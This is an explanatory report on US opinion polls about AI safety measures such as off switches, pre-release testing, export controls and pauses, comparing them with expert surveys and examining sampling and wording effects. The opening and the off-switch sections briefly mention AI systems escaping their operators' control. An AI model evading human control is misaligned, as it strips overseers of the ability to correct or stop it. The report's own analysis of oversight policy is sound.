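# Public support for AI safety measures and how it compares with expert judgement

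## The measures, the people asked and what a survey can show

AI safety measures are laws, technical requirements and company practices that aim to stop artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. Pollsters have asked the public about AI for more than a decade. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies and reports that support for regulating AI consistently outweighs opposition. Other researchers have asked specialists related questions. Many specialists support the same measures, but they disagree about whether the measures would work and whether any government would adopt them.

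The comparison matters for current policy decisions in the United States. The AI Policy Institute, an American organisation that polls voters on AI, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that federal proposals in 2026 differed on whether government review of the most capable models before release should be voluntary or compulsory. The proposals also differed on whether states could keep their own AI laws.

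### The measures

A kill switch, which some polls call an "off switch", is a means of slowing, suspending or shutting down an AI system in an emergency. The AI Policy Institute describes three places where someone could intervene. Upstream, governments or manufacturers could control access to the specialised chips that train and run the systems. Midstream, a developer could cut customers off from a model or restrict what it can do. Downstream, a data-centre operator could cut the power or the network connection. Cutting off customers does not disable copies of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

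Export controls are government limits on selling or sharing AI chips, chip-making equipment, software or models abroad. Polls tend to combine these. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the full questionnaire and results of its June poll, contains one question about limiting the sharing of "AI software and hardware" with China, Russia and other adversaries. Someone who wants to restrict chips but not software cannot answer it precisely.

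Mandatory testing is a legal duty to have an AI model checked for serious dangers, usually before release. It mostly applies to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. The term doesn't specify who does the checking. One question in the June poll was about a bill under which companies would run the tests themselves, and another was about a rule requiring companies to submit their models for government review.

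Polls also cover several less familiar measures:

- A third-party audit is a safety assessment by someone other than the developer.
- Disclosure rules oblige a developer to publish its test results.
- Incident reporting obliges it to tell an authority when something goes wrong.
- Whistleblower protection shields employees who report dangers. The bill in the June poll would bar retaliation and override non-disclosure agreements that keep staff quiet.
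- A pause or ban stops the development of more powerful systems, for a time or indefinitely. What the June poll called a ban was temporary: it would lift once research had proved such systems safe. Many people would call that a pause.

### Six judgements about one measure

Someone who answers "yes" to a question about mandatory testing may hold any of several opinions. Much confusion about the gap between the public and experts comes from comparing different kinds of opinion.

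| Judgement | Meaning | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Whether the respondent favours the measure when asked | Do you favour a law that requires testing before release? |
| Salience | How much the issue matters beside other issues | Would a candidate's position on testing change your vote? |
| Importance | How much the measure matters beside other ways to reach the same goal | Where does testing rank among these ten measures? |
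| Effectiveness | How much the measure would reduce a risk if carried out properly | If every developer complied, how far would the danger fall? |
| Technical feasibility | Whether current science and engineering allow it | Can today's tests detect the danger reliably? |
| Political feasibility | Whether a government is likely to adopt and enforce it | Will Congress pass such a law by 2030? |

Most polls measure support, and even questions that seem to be about salience often measure something else. For example, the June poll asked whether AI will become a more important political issue, which has respondents predict the country's politics rather than say what will decide their own vote.

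A person can favour a measure while doubting that it will happen. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) put a series of statements to European AI specialists in a Delphi study, a survey of an expert panel over several rounds. One statement was that robust instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade. Of those who answered, 86% (18 of 21) called this desirable and 28% (6 of 22) called it likely. At least twelve people must therefore have wanted the outcome without rating it as likely. Headlines saying that specialists "support" global governance or that they "doubt" it would both be accurate, and would describe largely the same people.

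Members of the public also distinguish between wanting regulation and expecting it to work. In a May 2023 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively, although support for regulation in Britain was high. Both the public and experts can want regulation and doubt that it will work, but pollsters have asked the public more often about what it wants than about what it expects.

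### Who counts as an expert

No register of AI experts exists, so survey researchers have to decide who qualifies, and they usually include people from four groups. Machine-learning researchers build and study models. Safety researchers study how models fail, and many presumably chose the field because they were already worried about the risks. Policy specialists know how legislatures and regulators behave. Company staff know what developers do internally, and have a financial stake in the rules. A machine-learning researcher is well placed to judge whether a test can detect a danger, but has no special expertise in predicting whether Congress will require that test.

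The broadest definition of an AI expert in common use comes from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Pew's researchers listed authors and presenters at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024, from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning meeting, to the AI in Finance Summit New York. They found email addresses for 7,933 people, and 1,013 of them, about 13%, completed the survey. Because nobody knows the true make-up of the profession, Pew could not weight the answers to match it, and it presents them only as the views of those who replied.

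Delphi panels are far smaller, so their results depend partly on who is invited. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on 272 experts, which is large for the method. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people and heard from 29. Their first round had eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. This panel ranked regulation's threat to innovation last among the key issues, and the researchers suspected that this was partly due to the panel's composition. The suspicion seems well founded. In the second round, 80% of the panel opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but ten extra company employees who favoured it would have cut that figure to a little over half.

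### Samples, weights and the margin of error

To survey the public, a pollster needs a sampling frame, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) describes as the list a researcher uses to contact people from the population. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a frame that covers nearly everyone, so that each person has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, for example, writes to randomly chosen households from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the US population, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join its panel. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 91% of the panel members it approached responded, but the rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who ignored the original invitation or later left the panel.

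An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers who join through advertisements, reward sites or sign-up pages. The AI Policy Institute found its 1,007 likely voters through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for such panels. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk at AAPOR's annual conference, the pollster Langer (2026) noted that Cint lists hundreds of panels, and found no details of how their owners create and manage them.

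Pollsters then weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. If young men are 12% of voters and 6% of the sample, each young man's answer counts double. The AI Policy Institute weighted by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. When weighting makes some answers count for much more than others, the result depends more on a few people, so chance affects it more.

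The margin of error shows how large that part is. For a simple random sample, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people who give an answer and n is the number of respondents. Pollsters normally quote it for p = 0.5, where it is widest. For 1,007 people the formula gives 3.1 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2. Working backwards, a margin of 4.2 points corresponds to

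n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.042)² ≈ 544

so the poll has roughly the precision of a simple random sample of 544 people. The institute does not show its calculation, but uneven weights are the likely reason. Statisticians call the ratio between the two numbers, here about 1.85, the design effect, and commonly estimate the effective sample by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares.

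The margin of error widens in other polls too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults from a probability panel, reports a design effect of 1.67, which raises the margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5. A week after its main June poll, the AI Policy Institute ran another with almost the same number of voters, 1,023. Its *Export Control Toplines* (2026) reports a margin of 3.9 points, which implies an effective sample of about 630.

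None of this matters much for a lopsided result. The headline finding of the main June poll was that 86% want a guaranteed off switch. With an effective sample of 544, the margin of error on that figure is about 2.9 points.

### What the margin leaves out

The margin of error measures only how much results would vary if a pollster repeated the same random selection many times. It does not cover bias, an error that pushes every repetition in the same direction. An opt-in panel can have the right number of people over 65 and still not represent that age group, since older people who answer online surveys for rewards may feel differently about AI from those who avoid the internet. Neither weighting by age nor a bigger sample can correct for that. If the AI Policy Institute had tripled its interviews, the margin would have shrunk to about 2.4 points, but any such bias would have stayed the same.

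Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online samples of about 5,000 US adults each with 28 official benchmarks, such as smoking rates and votes cast. The opt-in samples differed from the benchmarks by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the probability panels by 2.6. The opt-in sample from a marketplace, the type of source the AI Policy Institute used, was off by 6.4 points. With 5,000 respondents, the margin of error from chance alone is about 1.4 points before weighting, so most of the opt-in error must have been bias.

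For this reason, AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) allow a poll without random selection to report a measure of precision only if the pollster describes the underlying model and how it validated the assumptions. The AI Policy Institute gives its weighting targets but no such model. It cites a 2023 check in which the polling firm YouGov repeated a set of its questions and got similar answers. That is some reassurance, but YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, and two panels of volunteers could share a bias.

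Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection no longer signals accuracy. They work for a survey firm that sells both random and opt-in samples, but a 3% response rate lends their argument some support. In Pew's comparison, the probability panels overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came within 3. Pew also has an interest, since it runs one of the panels it tested. On balance, the benchmarks still favour random samples, but they measure facts about people's lives. There is no official record of Americans' opinions on AI off switches to check survey answers against.

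### Acquiescence bias

Question wording can bias survey answers even when the sample is perfect. Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a standard estimate of around 10% for its size in human surveys. Researchers usually detect it by giving half the respondents the opposite statement. Hill and Roberts (2023) did this with yes–no questions in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* and found that the standard wording made false beliefs look more common than they were.

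This problem could affect the off-switch question. Respondents saw the sentence "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" and chose between agree, disagree and not sure. They read no argument against it, and the published questionnaire contains no reversed version. Only three policy questions in the June poll asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement presented without arguments, and those three had the highest support, between 82% and 86%. Most of the other policy questions gave arguments for and against, the rest offered two options, and none had support above 78%. This pattern suggests that the format raised support but doesn't prove it, because the three statements may simply be more popular.

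Careless respondents add to the error. In Pew's comparison, 8% of adults in the opt-in samples said "Yes" to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, against 1% to 2% in the probability panels. If 8% of a sample agreed with everything, true support of 85% would appear as 86%, but true support of 50% would appear as 54%, so the distortion is larger when opinion is closely divided than when support is high. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, which traced a puzzling survey result to inattentive and fraudulent answers, found that attention checks help only in part.

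If acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, added ten points to the 86% support for an off-switch, support without it would still be 76%. Acquiescence is therefore a poor explanation for the majority, but it could explain much of the gap between the 86% and the 71% who backed pre-release testing after reading arguments on both sides.

### Three kinds of gap

The public and experts can differ in what share of them favour a measure, how they rank measures, and what they understand a measure to be.

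A difference in the level of support between the public and experts is the easiest gap to establish, provided both groups answer the same question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, reports that 66% of the public agreed that governments should immediately regulate AI systems that might have experiences of their own, compared with 41% of AI researchers.

The public and experts can rank measures differently even when majorities of both favour all of them. Voters in the June poll preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a RAND study of 24 US specialists, found nearly the reverse, with voluntary safety standards among the most promising options and mandatory ones among the least. But the voters stated a preference, whereas the specialists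 judged feasibility as well as desirability. Some of this apparent gap would probably close if both groups answered the same question.

The hardest gap to see is one in meaning, because people who understand a question differently can still give the same answer. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that its off-switch question did not specify a mechanism. A voter may picture a plug in a wall, while an engineer may wonder who would have the authority to shut the system down, how fast, and what would happen to a hospital that depends on it. Both can answer "agree" and want different laws. A pollster could narrow the gap by describing the mechanism, for instance a legal duty on data-centre operators to cut power within an hour of an official order, but would then be asking people about something few have considered.

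## Opinion polls on which measures people support

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked a group of likely voters about three AI safety measures. 86% agreed with an off switch for the most powerful systems, 71% supported a bill requiring companies to test such systems before release, and 64% supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with adversaries. The institute describes its work as independent research, but it publicly supports regulation. In *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), which announced a second poll, on chip exports, the institute's executive director, Daniel Colson, praised voters' support for "smart export controls". The institute publishes its questionnaires in full, so anyone can check the wording.

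The poll can't be used to rank the off-switch and export controls by support, because the two questions were worded differently. The off-switch item was a bare statement, but before judging export controls, voters read that supporters expect such limits to protect national security, and that critics expect them to hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own AI industries. The 22-point difference therefore reflects both people's preferences and the question format, in unknown proportions.

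The institute's second poll offers a partial check. It covered three bills on chip exports then before Congress. The poll described each bill in a sentence and gave no arguments against them.

| Measure | Arguments shown | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | None | 86% | 6% | 9% | 93% |
| Required tests before release | Both sides | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
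| Export controls | Both sides | 64% | 16% | 19% | 80% |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | None | 66% | 13% | 21% | 84% |
| MATCH Act | None | 63% | 14% | 23% | 82% |
| Chip Security Act | None | 60% | 15% | 24% | 80% |

Support for the chip bills averaged slightly below the 64% for export controls. It should have been higher if critics' arguments had greatly reduced support for export controls. The bills are narrower than the general idea, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that unfamiliarity matters more than the arguments. Most people have some idea of what an off switch is, but few have probably heard of the MATCH Act, and nearly a quarter of voters were unsure about it. Excluding unsure respondents narrows the gap in support between the off switch and export controls from 22 points to about 13. This assumes that they would split like everyone else if they made up their minds, which they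 may not.

A fairer ranking compares only the measures that voters read arguments about. Required tests (71%), cybersecurity requirements for developers (70%) and protection for whistleblowers (69%) are statistically tied at the top. Export controls and a permanent legal footing for the federal office that tests AI models follow at 64% each, and shared international safety standards come last at 55%. This ranking still depends on which objections the institute chose. For international standards, it told voters that China might carry on without restrictions, which probably worries most people more than the compliance costs it mentioned for cybersecurity.

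### The other polls

Several pollsters with less of a stake in the outcome asked about similar measures in 2025 and 2026, and most of them recruited people at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed largely the same people twice in 2026, and 1,241 took part both times. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, also has a panel recruited at random, and Labow (2026) summarises its autumn results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers almost the same dates. Quinnipiac's interviewers normally dial random telephone numbers, as they did for a July poll of registered voters. Fox News employs a Democratic and a Republican polling firm, which pick names at random from a national voter file, as Balara (2026) explains in *Voters see AI regulation as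 urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

Two further polls warrant more caution. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is a survey by Verasight, which combines random mailings and text messages with targeted online recruitment. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, covers only Republicans. The polling company Morning Consult did the fieldwork.

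| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Margin of error | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | May 8–10 | 750 Republican voters | ±4 points | Online panels |
| Fox News, Balara | May 15–18 | 1,002 registered voters | ±3 | Random, from the voter file |
| AI Policy Institute, main poll | June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters | ±4.2 | Opt-in panels |
| AI Policy Institute, chip bills | June 18 | 1,023 likely voters | ±3.9 | Opt-in panels |
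| Verasight | June 18–19 | 1,690 adults | ±2.8 | Partly random |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20; June 16–July 19 | 1,330 adults; 1,320 adults | ±3.5 (second wave) | Probability panel |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | ±3.5 | Usually random dialling |
| AP-NORC, Labow | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | ±2.9 | Probability panel |

Gallup ran a nationally representative survey in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological position. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, so the result measures general sentiment.

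### Off switches and human control

The closest thing to a check on the off-switch result is an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the US government, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half said the same of promoting technological innovation. Because AP-NORC selected people at random, its result makes it unlikely that the AI Policy Institute's 86% is merely a product of volunteer panels. However, someone can want human control of AI while doubting that an off switch would provide it.

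The AI Policy Institute also found that 82% of the voters it polled agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can show that they can control them. It found that 84% agreed with a related statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. They may not all have accepted both claims. If a voter considered the risk remote but saw no harm in Congress looking into it, neither agreeing nor disagreeing would have expressed that view accurately.

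In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. An off switch most obviously addresses the second danger. It could also stop some misuse, for instance if a developer cut off a customer who was planning an attack, but the developer would first have to notice. Support for an off switch therefore extends well beyond the people who are most worried about autonomous AI. Respondents may regard it as a basic safety feature, like the emergency stop on an escalator, and want one without having a particular disaster in mind.

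### Testing, audits and the power to block a release

Support for testing AI models depends on who would do it. The AI Policy Institute asked about three versions, each with arguments for and against. A bill requiring companies to run the tests had 71% support and 13% opposition. A formal review process that White House officials were considering had 65% support and 19% opposition. An existing arrangement, in which companies let government experts test their models, had 59% support and 23% opposition. Opposition grew as the government's role became more explicit. However, only the last version described cooperation already under way, so some opponents may have thought the existing arrangement was too friendly to the companies or too weak.

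Gallup's results suggest that people distrust the government as a tester. Vigers and Lall report that 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to test its own (respondents could evidently choose more than one option). Other polls also found strong support for third-party audits. In the Verasight poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. ARI found that 85% of Republicans supported audits to verify that systems were secure and posed no major national security risks.

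Verasight's figures probably overstate how many people have a settled view. Its answers on disclosure add up to 100% with no "unsure" category, so respondents with no opinion had to pick a side. Other questions in the same survey let people say they didn't know enough to answer, and many did. A third said they lacked the information to judge the regulations that AI companies had proposed for themselves. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to decide if a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation.

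Polls on testing agree surprisingly well once unsure respondents are excluded. The AI Policy Institute's 71% becomes 85%. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 76% of 2,000 adults wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release and 12% did not, which is 86% of those with an opinion. Among the Republicans in ARI's poll, 77% supported and 13% opposed a plan for the federal government to test advanced systems, which is also 86%. Proving that a system is safe is much harder than testing it, and developers might not be able to do it at all. The similar support for both proposals suggests that many people are endorsing the general idea of checking systems first, and would accept a wide range of laws that put it into practice.

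ARI's wording probably raised support for the federal testing plan. The question described the plan as one that President Trump was considering, and all the respondents were Republican voters. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, where the question did not mention Trump and listed critics' objections, 65% of Republicans supported government testing, 12 points fewer than in ARI's poll. Chance could plausibly produce a difference of only about 8 points between samples of those sizes. Trump's name, the missing objections or both could explain the gap, and asking ARI's question without his name would have helped to separate the two effects. Another ARI question was even weaker. Respondents could choose a safety review like the one for new medicines, mandatory government approval, or neither. The first two options are both forms of strict regulation, so the combined 91% who chose one of them is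 weak evidence of how many people want strict regulation.

Large majorities would also let the government stop a release. Verasight found 80% support for giving federal authorities the power to block a system found to pose a risk. ARI found that 81% of Republicans would let the government delay a system if national security experts had identified a serious cyber or biological threat. In both questions, the danger was already established. In practice, a regulator and a developer may disagree about whether the danger exists. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in such disputes, 49% chose the government, 31 points below the share who supported the power to block. Another 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure.

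### Export controls

The evidence on export controls is weaker. The AI Policy Institute's 64% and the 60% to 66% for the chip bills come from one organisation's polls of opt-in panels. The four results are consistent, but shared recruitment methods could have biased them all in the same direction.

The wording of the bill questions may also have affected the answers. The AI Policy Institute described the AI OVERWATCH Act as strengthening congressional oversight of exports to "countries of concern", and the Chip Security Act as making exporters report signs of diversion to banned countries. Few people would object to oversight or to catching smugglers. The descriptions left out lost sales and the possibility that China would develop its own chips faster. The MATCH Act question was the most concrete of the three, since it named the product (advanced chipmaking equipment) and the country (China),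 and it divided voters most sharply by party.

Support for export controls is also weak evidence that people worry about losing control of an AI system or releasing a dangerous one. Colson concluded from the results that voters see advanced chips mainly as a matter of national security. A voter who wants to keep chips from China may be happy for American companies to build the same AI systems as fast as they can.

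### International standards

Americans are more divided about working with other countries, and here too the results depend on the wording of the question. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of shared international safety standards and 26% against. Balara reports that registered voters split 51% to 49% when Fox News asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. Gallup asked about developing the technology itself with allies. Vigers and Lall found that 42% wanted to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% wanted to work with a smaller group, and 14% preferred to work alone.

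The obvious difference is the partner, since "other countries" includes rivals, while an ally is a country the government already trusts. On this evidence, safety agreements that leave out China would be more popular, but they would do less to stop someone from building a dangerous system. But ARI found that 77% of Republican voters supported even an agreement with China when the question specified that Trump would negotiate it and China would accept American rules.

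### Slowing or stopping development

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. How many want it to stop varies enormously with the question.

Two polls from the same few days in September 2026 show how much wording matters even in good samples. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development, and Labow reports that 64% of adults considered it too fast, about a quarter about right and 8% too slow. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, for a total of 77%. Chance could account for 4 or 5 points of the 13-point difference, so most of it must have another cause. Quinnipiac's "stop" option included an attractive reason for stopping and an end point, whereas AP-NORC asked only for a judgement about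 speed. People can also think the pace has been about right so far and still favour more caution from now on.

More people support a halt when they are asked about it on its own. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, reports in *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. Nearly three-quarters of those surveyed supported slow, heavily regulated development. These shares add up to well over 100%, so some people must have supported both, presumably without thinking of them as alternatives. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between a temporary ban and mandatory safeguards, only 21% chose the ban.

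The share of Americans who want to stop AI development could be reported as 21%, 30% or 65%. Quinnipiac's 30% is probably the best estimate of how many prefer a halt, because its poll let people choose slowing down instead and used a better sample. The 65% figure is closer to the share who would accept a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in the same month as the Quinnipiac poll, also reported that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

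### Differences between the parties

Democrats and Republicans differ little on most specific measures. The AI Policy Institute found that 72% of each party supported required tests. It also found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported an off switch, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Verasight survey, 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported independent review, and 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supported the power to block a release.

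Some forced choices in the main June poll produced wider gaps between the parties. For example, 73% of Democrats but 56% of Republicans preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation. Among the proposals that the poll presented one at a time, export controls divided the parties most, with support from 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats. With about 350 people from each party and uneven weights, the margin of error on that 11-point gap is 9 or 10 points, so the result would be weak evidence on its own, but the second poll supports it. In that poll, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of all three chip bills, by 9 points for the AI OVERWATCH Act, 11 for the Chip Security Act and 18 for the MATCH Act. In the main poll, they were also 9 points more favourable to government testing for national security risks. Presenting a measure as protecting America from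 foreign enemies seems to gain Republican support without losing a Democratic majority.

The parties differ even more on questions about the overall situation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer wave, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. AP-NORC found the same 22-point gap on whether AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing. A likely reason is that a Republican president led the government people were judging and opposed a slowdown, so Democrats could use either question to express disapproval of him. They can do that less easily with a question about requiring tests, because it concerns what companies should have to do.

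Independents are the least certain group. In the June poll, 29% had no view on giving the federal testing office a permanent legal basis, compared with 15% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans. 30% of independents had no view on the MATCH Act. Their lower support for many measures reflects this uncertainty more than opposition. For example, only 9% opposed required tests.

### Differences between age groups

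Older Americans support safety rules more than younger ones do in most of these polls. Balara reports that 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters aged 18 to 34 supported an off switch, 12 points below the overall figure. In the Verasight survey, 63% of the oldest group strongly supported disclosure of test results, compared with 47% of adults under 30.

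Polls disagree on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. In the institute's poll, 41% of the youngest voters were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of the oldest. In Annenberg's summer wave, however, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of those 65 and over, and the young were slightly more likely to say that the government had done too little (74% to 70%). Fortune reports that AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older.

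Differences in who took part could explain some of this. Annenberg and AP-NORC surveyed all adults, while Fox News and the AI Policy Institute surveyed voters, and young people who vote may be more confident about institutions and technology than those who don't. Careless answers from young members of opt-in panels could also pull young people's results towards the middle, though that can't explain the Fox News figures. Both patterns could also be real. Young adults may expect more harm from AI because they have more of their working lives ahead of them, but they also use it more and may be less inclined to see regulation as the answer. The surveys don't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations, so it is too early to conclude that young people are either relaxed or alarmed about AI.

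### Britain and other countries

Polling outside the United States gives a good idea of how much people want regulation in general, but much less information about their support for specific measures. AI SHARE, the database that Dreksler and colleagues draw on, is a useful guide to this polling. Researchers at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab built it to catalogue survey questions about AI by topic, and the version they describe covers studies from 2014 to 2023.

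In a September 2023 survey of Britons included in their review, 60% said their government was doing too little to regulate AI and only 3% said too much. Annenberg's figures for Americans in summer 2026 were 68% and 8%. Among Britons, 64% also considered international efforts insufficient, although in another survey 58% doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety. On a more concrete question, 64% wanted new regulations or laws to prevent job losses caused by AI. None of the British questions in the review is about an off switch, mandatory safety tests or chip exports.

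People in different countries disagree about who should regulate AI. In an international survey from October 2022, 67% supported a role for government and existing regulators, 67% for an independent AI regulator and 64% for industry, while 70% supported a combination. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compiles surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. However, trust in a regulator doesn't reliably show whether someone supports a particular measure. For example, people who distrust the government may support independent audits more than people who trust it, because they see more need for them.

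### Changes over time

Support for AI regulation was high before most people had used a chatbot. Dreksler and colleagues cite an international survey in which American support rose from 57% in 2020 to 66% in October 2022, and British support from 66% to 80%. ChatGPT came out the following month. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI then rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

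More recent changes in demand for regulation are small. The share of people who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68% between its two survey waves in 2026. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7, so opinion may not have changed. Comparing only the people who took part in both waves gives a slightly larger and more precise estimate of 3.4 points, but its interval still just includes zero. Any increase was probably greater among Republicans, who went from 53% to 58%, than among Democrats, who started at 77% and had less room to rise.

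Opinion about data centres has changed much faster than opinion about regulation. Opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between Annenberg's waves. Quinnipiac recorded an increase from 65% in March to 72% in September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Gallup (2026) also found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The contrast with regulation suggests that people have so far expressed their growing hostility to AI through complaints about its local and economic effects, which they can see on an electricity bill or at a building site.

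Other apparent trends come from comparing different questions. Gallup found 80% support for keeping safety rules in 2025, and Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent standards in 2026. Both questions involved accepting slower development, but only Gallup's offered a rival option. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development in a Fox News poll in December 2025. The following May, Fox News found 80% in favour of putting the public's protection first. These similar figures don't establish that opinion was stable, because the questions had different alternatives: staying ahead of countries like China in the first case and promoting innovation in the second. Dreksler and colleagues complain that inconsistent wording makes AI surveys hard to compare, and call for governments and research institutions to fund long-running polls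 with standard questions. Such polls are particularly needed for specific safety measures. The questions that Annenberg, Quinnipiac and Gallup have repeated concern regulation in general, data centres and jobs, so they can't show whether support for an off switch or mandatory tests rose or fell during 2026.

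## Trade-off questions and experiments on how firm the support is

People can tell a pollster that AI models should have to pass safety tests without giving anything up, learning what else the government could do, or having thought about the subject before. A simple support question therefore measures how many people like an idea, which is usually more than the number who would still support it once they knew its drawbacks or the alternatives.

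Researchers can test how firm support is by naming a cost, making people choose between policies, presenting arguments on both sides, or randomly varying a policy's features. A majority still supports AI safety rules in most of these tests, but its size depends heavily on the cost named or the alternative offered.

### Naming a cost

The easiest way to ask about a trade-off is to add "even if" to the question. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance and takes no money from companies, did this in a spring 2026 survey reported in its *AI Governance*. Respondents rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, and then judged versions that named a downside. 87% still considered accountability for AI's harms important even if it created liability risks for companies, and 86% said the same of verifying AI systems even if this slowed innovation. Fathom concludes that naming the downsides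 barely changed support.

These drawbacks were easy to accept, though, because both fall mainly on companies, and 74% of adults in the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards has a similar problem. Quinnipiac presented slower development as the drawback, but most respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway. A tougher question would involve something respondents could lose themselves, such as early access to a medicine that AI helped discover.

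### Choosing between policies

A forced-choice question asks respondents to pick between two policies, although pollsters often let them say they are unsure. The AI Policy Institute's main June 2026 poll included seven such questions about AI oversight.

| Option with more oversight | Chose it | Alternative | Chose it | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% | 14% |
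| Temporary ban on more powerful systems | 63% | No regulation | 17% | 19% |
| More focus on safety review | 69% | More focus on AI opportunity | 19% | 12% |
| Formal safety review | 68% | Light-touch oversight | 20% | 12% |
| Required government review | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led standards | 62% | Company-led standards | 24% | 14% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems | 21% | Mandatory safety and security standards | 66% | 13% |

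As a group, voters ranked mandatory standards first, a temporary ban second and no regulation last. Much of the support for a ban was opposition to having no regulation. While 63% of voters chose a ban over no regulation, only 21% preferred a ban to standards. At least 42% therefore backed a ban when the alternative was no regulation but didn't choose it when the alternative was standards.

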